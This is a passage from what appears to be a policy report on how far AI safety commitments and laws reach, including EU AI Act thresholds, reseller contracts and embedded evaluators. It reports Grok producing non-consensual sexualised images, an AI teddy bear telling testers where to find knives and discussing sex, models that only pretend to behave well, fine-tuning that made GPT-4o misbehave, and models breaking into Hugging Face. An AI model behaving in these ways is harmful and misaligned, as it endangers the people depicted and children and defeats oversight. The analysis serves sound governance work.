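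AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which counted sexualised images of children in a sample and extrapolated. Some of these images may not be illegal everywhere, but the number would be shocking even if it were several times too high.

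Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. On 26 January the EU began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Ofcom had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier and could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. According to the law firm Katten, Ofcom is examining whether X did so before introducing or modifying Grok. Such a duty is useful because it applies when a company adds an AI feature to an existing product.

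Grok also shows that a fix in one product may not reach related products. The chatbot is available inside X and as a separate app and website. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Around the same time, Guardian reporters used the standalone version to turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. They could then post the videos on X, which undid some of the benefit of the stronger protection there.

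Reuters ran a larger test, in which nine of its reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Grok's public account on X had meanwhile mostly stopped producing such pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or very similar requests. The samples are small and the drop could be due to chance, but a chatbot that complies with two-thirds of such requests clearly doesn't have a working safeguard.

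British law treated the two versions of Grok differently as well. If Grok posts a fake intimate image in a reply on X, X has duties to prevent it and take it down. Those duties don't apply if someone makes the same image in the standalone app without using web search or sharing it with other users there. Ofcom said it therefore couldn't investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It could consider only whether xAI had the age checks required for pornography, which stop children from seeing the image but don't protect the woman in it. Since 6 February, requesting such an image has been an offence, but that law applies to the user, not the company.

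The investigation was still open nine months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that people could view pornography on X from some accounts without a completed age check, and X had fixed the fault. The narrower case may finish sooner, but Ofcom has set aside X's duties on children's risk assessments without deciding whether X met them.

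### The European ban on intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban forbids putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, putting one on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from making such content, and using a system for that purpose.

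The second part matters most for large developers. An app that advertises undressing people is easy to classify, but Grok was a general chatbot that also did it. Because this part depends on whether the provider took reasonable precautions, a company can't avoid it by describing its product as general-purpose.

"Reasonable" leaves room for dispute. The European Parliament's earlier position would have exempted systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a million abusive requests and lets 10,000 through. A company could call that a reasonable effort, but the people in those 10,000 pictures would be unlikely to call it effective. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies were open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

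Another dispute could arise over open-weight models. The ban applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only the trained weights might argue that it has not put a system on the market. The ban would still cover anyone who builds an undressing app from those weights, though an anonymous operator abroad is much harder to fine.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but with so many sites still online, authorities can't rely on the operators alone.

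On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services and whether they have assessed the risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that breach the ban itself can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Google and Meta, but not Apple, had already promised in the Thorn principles to remove services that "nudify" children from their platforms and search results. In 2024 the payment services Cash App and Square also told the White House that they were curbing payments to companies that produce such images. These pledges can affect operators who would never sign a commitment themselves.

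### Toys and apps built on another company's model

A developer's safeguards for its own app often don't extend to other companies' products built on its models. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but in 2025 FoloToy was selling Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

PIRG, an American consumer group, tested Kumma and several other AI toys that autumn. Kumma did worst. The bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. PIRG also found that the toys' safeguards weakened in longer conversations. A child may talk to a toy for an hour, so a safety check lasting a few minutes could miss this problem.

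After PIRG published its findings in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its toys off sale. Kumma was back on sale within weeks, reportedly running on newer OpenAI models. OpenAI's rules for customers already covered the bear and let OpenAI act quickly, but it acted only after outsiders had bought and tested the toy. How a developer writes customers' duties into its contracts, and whether it checks compliance before a product goes on sale, can matter more than whether the model itself passed its tests.

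A developer may not know that its model is in a toy. In December PIRG reported problems with a toy rabbit whose maker, Alilo, advertised it as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and was looking into whether the company was using its models. A toymaker can get access to a model through a reseller, or falsely claim to use one.

Signatories to the Thorn principles agreed to encourage "developer ownership" of safety and to try to provide information about their models, including a section on child safety. That information could help a careful toymaker choose a model, but the principles don't require the supplier to check what the toymaker does. They concern sexual harms, so they don't cover advice about knives.

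SB 243 could apply to a toy like Kumma. The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces answers likely to provoke an emotional response, and a talking bear is largely meant to provoke one. FoloToy would probably be the operator, because it offers the chatbot to the user. OpenAI supplies the model to FoloToy, so it would probably have no duties under the law for that toy. The duty would then fall on the company that knows how old its customers are, but that company may also have the least money and expertise for testing.

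### Function or maker

Most of these rules depend on what a product does, while the pledges and the FTC's inquiry depend on which company makes it.

| Rule | What brings a product into scope | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry, 2025 | The company is one of seven recipients | Smaller apps and toymakers |
| California's SB 243 | It can sustain a human-like relationship | The company that supplied the model; minors whose age the operator doesn't know |
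| UK Online Safety Act, as of February 2026 | Users share content, it searches the web, or it produces pornography | Illegal images and harmful advice in private chats |
| China's rules on human-like services | It imitates a person and engages users emotionally | Dependence on an assistant with no human-like character |
| EU duty to disclose AI | It interacts with people | Attachment among users who know it is AI |
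| EU ban on intimate imagery | It exists to make such images, or lacks reasonable measures to prevent them | Operators that authorities can't reach; other harmful deepfakes |

A rule based on function, like a promise that names a product, still applies when the product's model changes. The rule also covers startups that were unknown when it was written. But it needs a definition, and companies can design products to fall outside it. For example, an app maker could call its companion a study helper and remove the features that make it look like a friend, while students continued to confide in it.

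A list of makers is easier to check, because anyone can see whether xAI's name is on it. It also suits duties that only a large developer can carry out, such as removing abusive images from training data. But the list goes out of date as new companies appear, and a listed company's promise may cover only one of its products. If xAI had promised in January 2026 to stop "Grok on X" from undressing people, it could have kept that promise while the Grok app still did it.

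## How to widen a commitment

Widening a commitment takes a series of choices, and it helps to make them in order because later choices depend on earlier ones. A useful test case is the imaginary company from the discussion of definitions, which has a strong model A, a slightly weaker model B, an image generator, and a free app with 200 million users that runs on its weakest model, C. None of the frontier definitions covered the app.

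### List every model and product

The list should be based on what people, including the company's own staff, can use today, because a list of launches would leave out internal models, government versions and old models that some customers still use. Each entry should show who can use the model or product, roughly how many people do, which tools it can operate, which version the company last tested, and which promise applies, since an entry with no promise is a coverage gap.

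Only the company can complete this list, so the commitment should require the company to publish it. The company can give only a count of anything it has to keep confidential. From an entry such as "three internal models and one government version", the public would learn that four models exist outside the public list, without rivals learning much.

The list should also show which models work together. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could pose a serious risk.

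### Choose what the promise attaches to

A promise can attach to a model, a product, a use or the whole company.

| Attached to | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Abilities that come from training, such as help with making a pathogen | Leaves out filters, apps and the company's own security |
| Product | Promises to users, such as protections for teenagers | The same model in another product |
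| Use | Harm in a known setting, such as medical advice | Nobody can list every use in advance |
| Whole company | Security, staff vetting, incident reports | Can be too general to check |

Most drafters have defined coverage by model, usually for practical reasons. Training compute is easy to calculate and correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that while progress came mainly from scale, governments could roughly predict the next advance because they could see who was buying the chips and energy.

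That advantage shrinks as developers find other ways to improve models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would keep a model-based definition but have a government body update it based on the capabilities that matter for each risk. This could work for a law, but a voluntary pledge usually has no such body, so its signatories would have to agree on each update themselves.

Attaching duties to uses can produce odd results. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk paperwork for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

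### The case for covering the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much this year. They would leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules.

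The first reason they give is that training compute is getting harder to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run halfway through, or let a model go on learning after release, and whoever drafts a threshold has to decide whether each of these counts toward the total. A compute threshold can miss a strong small model. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a California bill of that year.

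Some risks don't come from a model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. A promise about models doesn't cover either failure, however many models it includes.

If a company's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold doesn't create this incentive, because the company can't escape it by looking less carefully.

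Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug company is unlikely to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in one department of a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law regulates many financial firms as a whole. An AI developer that constantly updates its service and runs it on its own computers seems more like the bank.

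One objection is that a company could split its spending between subsidiaries. Two units that each spend $900 million would both fall below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat such units as one company, and that attempts to split spending would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. No one can rely on a court to combine the units under a voluntary pledge, so the pledge should name the businesses the signatory controls.

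The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that company-wide duties would still be needed for the leading developers, but that dealing with the others might require restrictions on who can have or use certain models, which could threaten personal liberty.

A company-wide duty can also be vague. Under the September 2026 Accord, each signatory is expected to monitor "its models", and a company could monitor them well on average while neglecting the one that children use.

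Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that sign them, and the term "frontier model" limits them further to those companies' strongest models. A drafter can remove that second limit for duties such as security and incident reporting, so that they apply to the whole company, and keep it for expensive tests that only make sense for strong models. Lawfare describes a binding version of this company-based approach, in which an industry body would set rules that apply to every frontier developer with the force of law.

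### "Everything except" or "only these"

A scope clause can either list what it covers or cover everything except what it lists. The first kind is easier to sign and budget for, but it leaves out any product that nobody thought of. The second kind covers such a product until someone makes a case for excluding it.

When a commitment covers only certain products, companies can promote similar ones that they say fall outside it, as makers of baby milk did. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which sets the policy of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a code against advertising breast-milk substitutes to the public. The code covers infant formula, as well as other milks if companies present them as a replacement for breast milk. Manufacturers then promoted milks for toddlers, which they said the code didn't cover. Toddler milk often came in packaging much like that of the same brand's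 infant formula, so advertising the toddler milk could also help sell the formula. In 2016 the WHO clarified that the code covered milks marketed for children up to the age of three.

The marketing of toddler milk is good evidence that companies will promote a product that falls just outside a definition. It is weaker evidence that the definition caused the promotion, because toddler milk was profitable in its own right.

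In some respects, AI developers have less reason to substitute, because a company that kept a model weak just to avoid a safety test would lose customers to stronger rivals. But a company loses almost nothing by calling a strong model "experimental" or its release minor. The risk of substitution is therefore greatest where the scope depends on a label the company chooses, and a drafter should use "everything except" wording there first.

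An "everything except" commitment also covers trivial products, such as a spelling checker. This is tolerable only if the duties attached to them are very light.

### Match the duties to the risk

Suppose a company makes twelve releases a year and a full safety review takes one team six weeks. Reviewing every release fully would take 12 × 6 = 72 team-weeks. Giving three releases a full review and the other nine a one-week check would take 3 × 6 + 9 × 1 = 27 team-weeks, which is 45 fewer. These figures are illustrative, but real reviews also differ greatly in how much work they take.

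The cheaper plan could miss faults that appear only in long conversations, like the safeguard failures in the AI toys that PIRG tested. It could also miss hidden abilities that testers may need weeks to bring out. If the company puts a release in the wrong group at the start, any faults in it will get only a week's attention.

Suppose that each year, one of the nine releases given a light check has a serious fault. A full review would find it 90% of the time, and a one-week check 50%. The plan with light checks then misses 0.4 more serious faults a year on average, and saves about 112 team-weeks for each extra fault missed. That may be a fair trade if the fault is an embarrassing answer, but a terrible one if it is help with a weapon.

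A company can reduce the problem by choosing two of the nine at random for a full review. This adds 2 × 5 = 10 team-weeks, for a total of 37. Over several years, these reviews also give the company some evidence of how much its quick checks miss.

Whether a release gets a full review should depend on more than its capability. If releases were ranked by capability, Model C would probably get a one-week check, although 200 million people use it. A better rule would require a full review of any release that is very capable, has very many users, can act on other computer systems, or is likely to attract children. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, similarly calls for companies to tailor risk assessments to the setting in which they deploy a model. For systems that government agencies use, it calls for tests of the whole system with its safeguards,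 because testing the model alone may not show what users will encounter.

### Write a rule for new versions

Developers change their models constantly, so repeating a six-week review after every small adjustment would be impractical. OpenAI suggests clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. These thresholds require a fixed baseline against which to compare later versions.

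Suppose a company must repeat its review when a model's score on a hacking test rises by 10 points, and it then makes five updates that each add 3 points. If it compares each version with the one before, it never has to repeat the review, even though the score rises by 15 points in total. If it instead compares each version with the last one it fully reviewed, the fourth update triggers a new review because the score has risen by 12 points.

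A score also misses changes outside the model. A company can give a chatbot a long-term memory, connect it to users' bank accounts or open it to younger users without retraining the model. The rule should list such changes as triggers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models they are training, storing or deploying, which avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Between reports, developers would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large capability gain or a marked risk of severe harm, whatever they called that decision. Regular reports work well for slow changes, but with those alone the public might hear about a harmful update months late. A commitment can use both methods by setting a fixed reporting date and including a short list of changes that must be disclosed sooner.

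### Pass duties on to business customers

A developer that sells access to its models can write safety duties into its contracts. The useful duties are specific, requiring the customer to tell the developer what the product is and who will use it, keep certain filters on, test the product before selling it, and report serious incidents within a few days. The developer keeps the right to inspect the product and to cut off access.

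The contract also has to bind resellers. OpenAI had no direct relationship with the maker of the toy rabbit advertised as using its model, so its customer terms may never have applied to that company. A reseller should have to pass on the same duties to its customers and tell the developer about high-risk products.

The developer can't inspect every customer, but it could inspect products for children and products that give medical advice before they go on sale, and sample the rest. Small customers will struggle to run long tests, so the developer should supply ready-made ones or do the testing itself. Some customers will lie about what they are building. Contracts are much less effective for open-weight models, because a developer can attach a licence to the model but can't cut off access to a copy once someone has downloaded it.

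### Fix dates, exceptions and a public record

Every duty in a commitment needs a deadline, because it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise with no date. The commitment must also specify what happens if a deadline is missed. OpenAI proposes that a company could release its model without penalty if the government's testers missed a legal deadline because they lacked staff or equipment. This would protect companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it could also reward a company for handing over its model late. The testers' time limit should therefore start only when they have all the access they need.

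Each exception needs a reason, a person responsible for it and an end date. Without an end date, an exception that made sense for one product launch can last for years.

The public record should begin before the promise takes effect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's delayed training run, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that wants credit for a delay could give its planned dates to an outside evaluator in advance, without revealing them to competitors.

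### A sample clause and two awkward products

The following clause puts these choices together. The numbers are placeholders.

> This commitment covers every AI model and product that the company, or any business it controls, develops, offers or uses, except those on its public list of exceptions. The company will complete a one-week check before anyone outside the development team uses a covered model or product. It will complete a full review first if the model or product passes a published capability threshold, can act on outside computer systems, has more than ten million users or is likely to attract children. The company will repeat this process when it changes the tools, memory, filters or intended users of a model or product, or when test scores have changed by a published amount since the last full review. Business customers must accept the same duties for what they build and pass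 those duties on to anyone they supply. Each exception needs a published reason and ends after six months. The company will update its public list of models, products, reviews and exceptions every quarter.

The first awkward product is the free app with 200 million users. The company adds a memory feature that lets the chatbot recall what a user told it last month. Model C hasn't changed, so a promise about new models wouldn't apply. Under the sample clause, adding the memory triggers step 3, and the app then needs a full review because it has so many users.

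But the clause doesn't list the harms a review must look for, so the company could leave out emotional dependence, as the frontier frameworks do. The drafter should add that a review covers the harms the product's own users are most likely to face, as well as the severe risks in the company's framework.

The second product is a talking bear. A toymaker with five employees builds it on model B, which it gets through a reseller. The bear isn't the AI company's own product, so points 1 to 3 don't cover it. Point 4 covers it if the reseller has passed the duties on, but then the toymaker must do a full review that would take a team six weeks. It will probably skip the review or do it badly.

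The clause therefore needs another sentence that requires resellers to tell the company about any children's product before it goes on sale, and requires the company to carry out the review. The company could charge for the review. A toymaker could still avoid it by hiding what it was selling.

### Reasons to keep the scope narrow

The simplest argument against a wide commitment is that it spreads skilled testers too thin. People who can test an AI model well are scarce, and a company that assigns them to a spelling checker has fewer left for its strongest model. Few other developers could reassign as many people as Anthropic, which has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

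Smaller firms would be burdened most. The less demanding review plan, at 27 team-weeks, would be a minor burden for a company with thousands of employees, but it would occupy a startup's only engineering team for half the year. Lighter duties for firms below a certain size would help, but would leave some risky products with light duties.

Regulators also have limited attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that rules covering too many models would draw regulators away from the most serious risks, especially since governments have few technical experts. OpenAI makes a similar case for limiting mandatory government evaluations to the most capable systems. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer of its models evaluated, but a small testing agency couldn't examine every model.

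Companies may also refuse to sign a wide commitment, or leave it later. Suppose ten companies would each sign a narrow pledge covering three of their twelve releases a year, for a total of 30. If only two would sign a wide pledge covering all twelve, it would cover 24. The wide pledge would need at least three signatories to cover more releases than the narrow one. It may need more than three to reduce risk, because the companies that don't sign could be the careless ones.

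These are good reasons to keep burdensome duties narrow, but they have less force against duties that take little time, such as publishing a list of products. If a company refuses to do even that, the refusal is useful information about the company.

A drafter can also start narrow and widen the scope on a schedule. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should release rough safety commitments early and keep improving them, much as they do with products, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they list. However, a company that is free to revise a commitment can also weaken it.

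### How a promise spread from one company to another

Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a commitment that widened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The commitment therefore mostly covers the company and its activities, so a model doesn't have to be new or released to be covered.

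Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to any particular measure.

Amodei thinks competition for staff helps good practices spread. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Zvi likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Public pressure probably also helped in this case, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

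Anthropic then had to turn the promise into an agreement. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require the removal of information in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those removals without revealing the removed information.

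That week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The final terms are better than those early demands but narrower than "employee-like access" might suggest, because many employees presumably know how the company's models are built.

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Someone told only that Anthropic "has outside evaluators" could easily overestimate how freely SecureBio can publish.

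Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's standard, evaluators of its strongest models need financial and operational independence, enough access, freedom to publish, and expertise, including the ability to notice when a model is only pretending to behave well. Independence is the hardest to show, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. A clause that copies this arrangement should let someone else choose at least one evaluator, and should list the information that remains off limits.

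### How Anthropic's pause pledge shrank

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since the most advanced models may soon come from less careful developers if one careful company stops while its rivals continue. But AI companies are often only months apart, so a pledge that depends on a significant lead would usually not apply. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the size of a lead, since the leading models may be unreleased.

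Nathan Calvin of Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thinks conflict with its stated mission. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the list and Amodei's reply, in which he named choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. In November 2026 Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and the company did delay a training run. Its conduct that autumn was in some ways more cautious than its written policy required, but a company can abandon a delay more easily if it hasn't promised it.

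Calvin lists a second way that a commitment can come to cover less. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, and Calvin says that framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi concludes that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". A drafter can guard against this by stating which document prevails if the two differ.

A company can always withdraw a voluntary promise, but it can agree to make withdrawal slow and visible. It could promise to give 90 days' public notice before weakening any duty, and to keep the old terms for models already in training. The notice would give employees, customers and governments time to object before the change took effect.

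### Antitrust limits on joint promises

Companies that widen their commitments together face a legal risk that a company acting alone mostly avoids. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to produce less or improve a product more slowly can look like an attempt to cheat customers.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared.

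*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In it, they asked the government to support a global effort. Publicly agreeing with an essay is not a contract to slow down, and a complaint presents only one side. But a suit can discourage companies from talking to each other even if it fails.

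The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces competition with "collective restraint", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

In his September essay, Amodei called certain forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Their positions are compatible if companies start with measures each can adopt alone, such as embedded evaluators. In June, OpenAI had also asked for legal certainty that would let developers share information about threats, testing methods and lessons from incidents.

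The safest commitment is a separate promise by each company to test and report, with no terms that depend on what competitors do. A promise to slow down "if our rivals do" is riskier because it invites rivals to agree. A shared testing method is usually easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of development, because it can make products better without restricting how many of them companies sell or how fast companies improve them. Companies need advice from antitrust lawyers before they discuss any joint limit on speed, and such a limit probably also needs a law. White House support for a deal doesn't by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law.

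## Laws that cover what the pledges leave out

A law avoids the antitrust risk of a joint promise, because competitors who obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It also binds companies that would never sign a pledge. But lawmakers must still decide which models and developers to cover. The European Union and three American states have mostly based that decision on training compute and revenue.

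### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must document its model, inform businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

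The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission will usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of thumb.

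A model that passes that number isn't necessarily general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which doesn't qualify. An image generator probably does, although the Seoul definition left it out. A model that can only process DNA probably doesn't, so the Act covers most specialised biology models no better than the pledges do.

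A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, that test would be as hard to apply as the Seoul footnote, so the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A provider should estimate this total before the main training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, so it can't wait until release to declare the model "not frontier".

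The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that filters or other safeguards make a model safe enough to exempt. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company can set a threshold that its safeguards keep the model from crossing.

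The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, so the test for leaving the class in effect changes even though the test for entering it is fixed. A model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might be refused an exemption this year but get one in two years, when the leading models are much stronger.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's criteria include the number of users, so this could cover the imaginary company's model C, which has 200 million users. Until the Commission designates it, C has only the basic duties.

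EU law covers updates more easily than the pledges do. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts, including later fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life. The provider must keep its documents current and keep assessing systemic risks throughout, even for updates it considers minor. Releasing a model in a free app or a commercial preview also counts as putting it on the market.

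It is less clear when the law covers internal use. The guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a bank's loan applications would qualify, but one that only helps researchers design its successor might not, because the company could argue that its current products don't depend on that research. Risk assessment for a model the company plans to sell begins with the main training run, so the gap mostly concerns powerful models it never intends to sell.

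The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas the first White House pledges excluded GPT-4 permanently.

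The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disagrees with one of the Commission's numbers can challenge it in court, but the Commission will probably use that number until a court rules against it.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that changes another developer's model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission considers the company a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indication of such a change.

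The threshold is a fraction because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model. With a fixed number, the same change could make someone responsible if the model was large and leave them exempt if it was small. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

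For an ordinary model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. For a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the risk duties and must notify the Commission. The reasoning is that the original developer can't foresee what such a large change will do.

The weakness is that dangerous changes often take little compute. Suppose someone fine-tunes the imaginary company's model B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, on 6,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each. That adds up to three million tokens, about one four-millionth of the original training data. Betley and colleagues also used 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o behave badly on unrelated questions.

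The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle argue that a small change had significantly altered a model's systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third. A modifier could reasonably rely on that. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, and both would be below the threshold.

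The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. For now, the threshold does much more to protect small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes than to protect the public from someone who adapts a model for a bad purpose. Other laws may punish what that person does with the model, but the rules on models will rarely apply.

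Open-weight developers can skip some documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they don't charge for it. They lose this exception if they limit the licence to research or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. The exception also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. By contrast, the unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out open models even when they are state of the art.

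### The EU code of practice

The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed ways to comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act, so refusing to sign has much smaller consequences than refusing a White House pledge.

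PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the AI Act's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright rules. Both companies still have to meet every duty in the Act that applies to their models. For the parts they haven't signed, they have to show the Commission another way that they comply, and they can expect more questions.

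The code also requires signatories to assess the risks of weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped the last of these from its own framework, where it was called persuasion, three months before signing the code.

A signatory can skip some steps, including evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Broadly, the earlier model's risks must be acceptable, and the new model must score no higher than it on suitable quick benchmarks and have no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that could raise the risk.

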